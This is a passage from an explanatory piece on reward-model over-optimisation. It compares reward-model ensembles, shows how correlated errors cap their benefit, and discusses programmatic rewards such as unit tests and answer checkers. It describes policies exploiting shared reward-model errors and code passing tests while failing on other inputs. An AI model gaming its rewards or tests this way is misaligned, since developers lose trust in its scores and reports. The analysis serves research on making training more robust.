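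The experiments used a gold reward model and training labels with either no errors or 25% errors. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the reward models' lowest score or penalising their disagreement showed no over-optimisation. Plain averaging did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and produced a noticeably worse policy.

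None of the three methods helps when the models share an error. If all five give a padded answer 3 points and a better, shorter one 2, the padded answer wins on the average and on the lowest score, and there is no disagreement to penalise. More generally, suppose each model's error has variance V and any two models' errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error across k models is

V × (c + (1 − c) / k).

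With c = 0.5, five models cut the variance to 60% of V, and no number of models can cut it below 50%. Models trained on the same labels will also share any bias in those labels, and adding more models can't remove the error this causes.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Both kinds beat a single model, but members of even the more varied ensembles shared error patterns that a policy could exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on combining specialised reward models, describes designs that need less compute, such as several scoring layers on one shared network. Members that share most of their parameters are likely to share more of their mistakes.

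### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers do not need a learned reward model. A program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, run unit tests on code or check that a reply stays within a word limit. Because developers write the rule directly instead of training a network to infer it from examples, there is no fitting gap, and the same rule applies to unusual responses.

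The rule can still differ from the intended objective. Unit tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down, so code can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. A maths checker that tests only the final answer accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Liu and colleagues point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Many requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. When a beginner asks for an explanation of a proof, a program may be able to verify the proof, but a person or a learned reward model has to judge whether a beginner could follow the explanation.

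The R-Align results suggest why developers might use both kinds of reward. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge improved greatly on open-ended chat, but its scores fell slightly on two tasks where a program could have supplied the reward, from 77.6 to 76.5 on a set of competition maths problems and from 50.8 to 49.4 on a coding test.
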